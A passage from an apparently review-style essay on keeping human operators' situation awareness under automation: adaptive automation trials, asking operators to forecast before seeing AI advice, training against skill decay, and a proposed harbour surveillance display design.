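Letting operators choose when to use automation has also had mixed results. In the submarine experiments by Chen, Visser, Loft and a colleague, awareness was lower with automation even when participants could switch it on and off. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found a benefit for comprehension. They had 24 Army aviators perform four cockpit-like tasks at once while a computer estimated their workload from the demands of the scenario. The computer either took over and returned tasks automatically (forced) or suggested the change and let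 the aviator decide (voluntary). In half of the sessions, a panel also showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for transferring tasks. The SAGAT scores run from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel hidden, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Panel hidden, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Panel visible, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
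| Panel visible, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary changes. But one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated, and people who had made the changes themselves would naturally remember. Perception was somewhat worse with voluntary changes, perhaps because each suggestion took attention from the tasks.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that hiding the panel improved projection and reduced workload, and they recommend hiding it by default. But their data show much higher projection scores with the panel visible. Monitoring performance and multitasking efficiency, the only two workload measures on which the panel made a significant difference, were also higher with it visible. Either the published scores or the conclusions must be wrong, so the recommendation is unsafe to follow until the discrepancy is resolved. The projection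 questions were also odd. One asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with anticipating events in flight.

Trials of adaptive automation disagree partly because they treat opposite problems. In the air traffic studies by Kaber's group, the computer helped people when they were overloaded, while Di Flumeri and colleagues' system took help away when people were underloaded. The harbour officer could need more help on a summer afternoon and less at four in the morning. Each change also creates a hand-over. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) find in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that unsafe human actions in supervising autonomous ships occur mostly during hand-overs and emergencies.

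### Asking for the person's forecast first

A more direct way to protect projection is to have the officer make a forecast before seeing the machine's. This requires the officer to look at the track and extrapolate it, active processing that a displayed forecast makes unnecessary.

The closest tests are of decisions made with AI advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting AI recommendations to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some designs made people think first, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. As a group, the designs that made people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

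Answering first can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with that advice, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

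Neither experiment measured whether people got better at working without the aid. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a school experiment, reported in 2025, in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with or without an AI assistant. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers largely removed this harm. Students who used that version did no better than those who had practised without AI, so the result is stronger evidence that such a design can protect a skill than that it can improve one.

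It is hard to find studies that directly test how making a forecast before seeing the AI's affects people's ability to project moving tracks unaided. The case for using this procedure in a harbour therefore rests on analogy with studies of tasks involving meals, X-rays and mathematics.

Even if the procedure did not improve the officer's skill, it would provide a way to measure that skill. An officer who makes eight forecasts per watch and works twenty watches a month produces 160 forecasts, which the system can later compare with what the vessels did. If about 70% are correct, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points due to chance. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline long before a breakdown reveals it, provided the traffic was about equally hard to predict in both months.

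### Practice and training

Regular practice without the aid is meant to preserve the skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. But hand-flying may be the wrong part to practise. The 747 pilots described earlier mostly had sound basic control but had trouble keeping track of the route. For the harbour officer, unaided practice should mean working out closest approaches and possible turns from bare tracks. Nobody seems to have established how often this would be necessary.

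There is better evidence that people can learn to anticipate. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues reported in 2009 that young drivers who had completed a short computer course looked towards about 64% of the places where a hidden hazard might emerge, compared with about 37% for untrained drivers. The test took place on real roads without automation, so it doesn't show whether trained people would keep anticipating after years of reliable forecasts.

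Training that includes automation failures mainly protects perception and comprehension, by teaching people to check the automation. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but their checking was still incomplete. Participants in Sethumadhavan's air traffic study did not become noticeably more careful after a single failure, so one failure may not be enough.

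Telling people how well they are judging the aid may not be a substitute. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants received feedback meant to match their trust to the aid's reliability, but the feedback did not make their use of the aid more accurate.

### The harbour display

A display built on the better-supported of these measures would keep the fused picture but attach a reason to each label and let the officer open the separate radar and camera reports with one touch. When the boat is 10 km east of the site, the officer would see something like this:

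| On the screen | Level it should help |
| --- | --- |
| Boat symbol with an uncertainty ellipse and the age of the last report | Perception |
| Two symbols in place of one if radar and camera differ by more than 1,265 m | Perception |
| "Passing traffic: clears site by 1 km if it holds course" | Comprehension |
| One line past the site and another to it, marked "if it turns now: 1,005 seconds" | Projection |

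For a few vessels, the system would at first hide both lines but show the track. It would ask the officer to mark where the vessel will be in five minutes and to name one thing that would change that forecast. The machine's forecast would then appear beside the officer's mark. If the two were far apart, the separate sensor reports would open automatically so that the officer checks the evidence before defending either answer. In training, the system would sometimes swap two tracks or freeze one, and the officer would have to notice and continue using only the radar.

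Making these forecasts takes up some of the time that automation saved. If each forecast takes 20 seconds, one round of thirty vessels takes ten minutes, and repeating it every ten minutes would fill the whole watch. Limiting the question to four vessels an hour would reduce this to 80 seconds an hour. Designers could reserve the question for unidentified vessels that could reach the site within 20 minutes, since a wrong forecast would matter most for those.

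But high-stakes moments often allow the least time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds, and a 20-second question would have taken a third of it. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also advise caution about extending transparency to time-critical uses. The system therefore has to ask its question early, when the boat is still a quarter of an hour away, and should never delay an urgent warning to ask it.

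The system also has to identify which moments are high-stakes. If the trigger depends on the classifier's label, a hostile boat labeled as a fishing boat will never prompt a question. A trigger based on distance and speed avoids this because any vessel close enough to reach the site would count as high-stakes until the officer has confirmed what it is. A few questions about randomly chosen vessels on quiet nights would add little work and give the officer practice.
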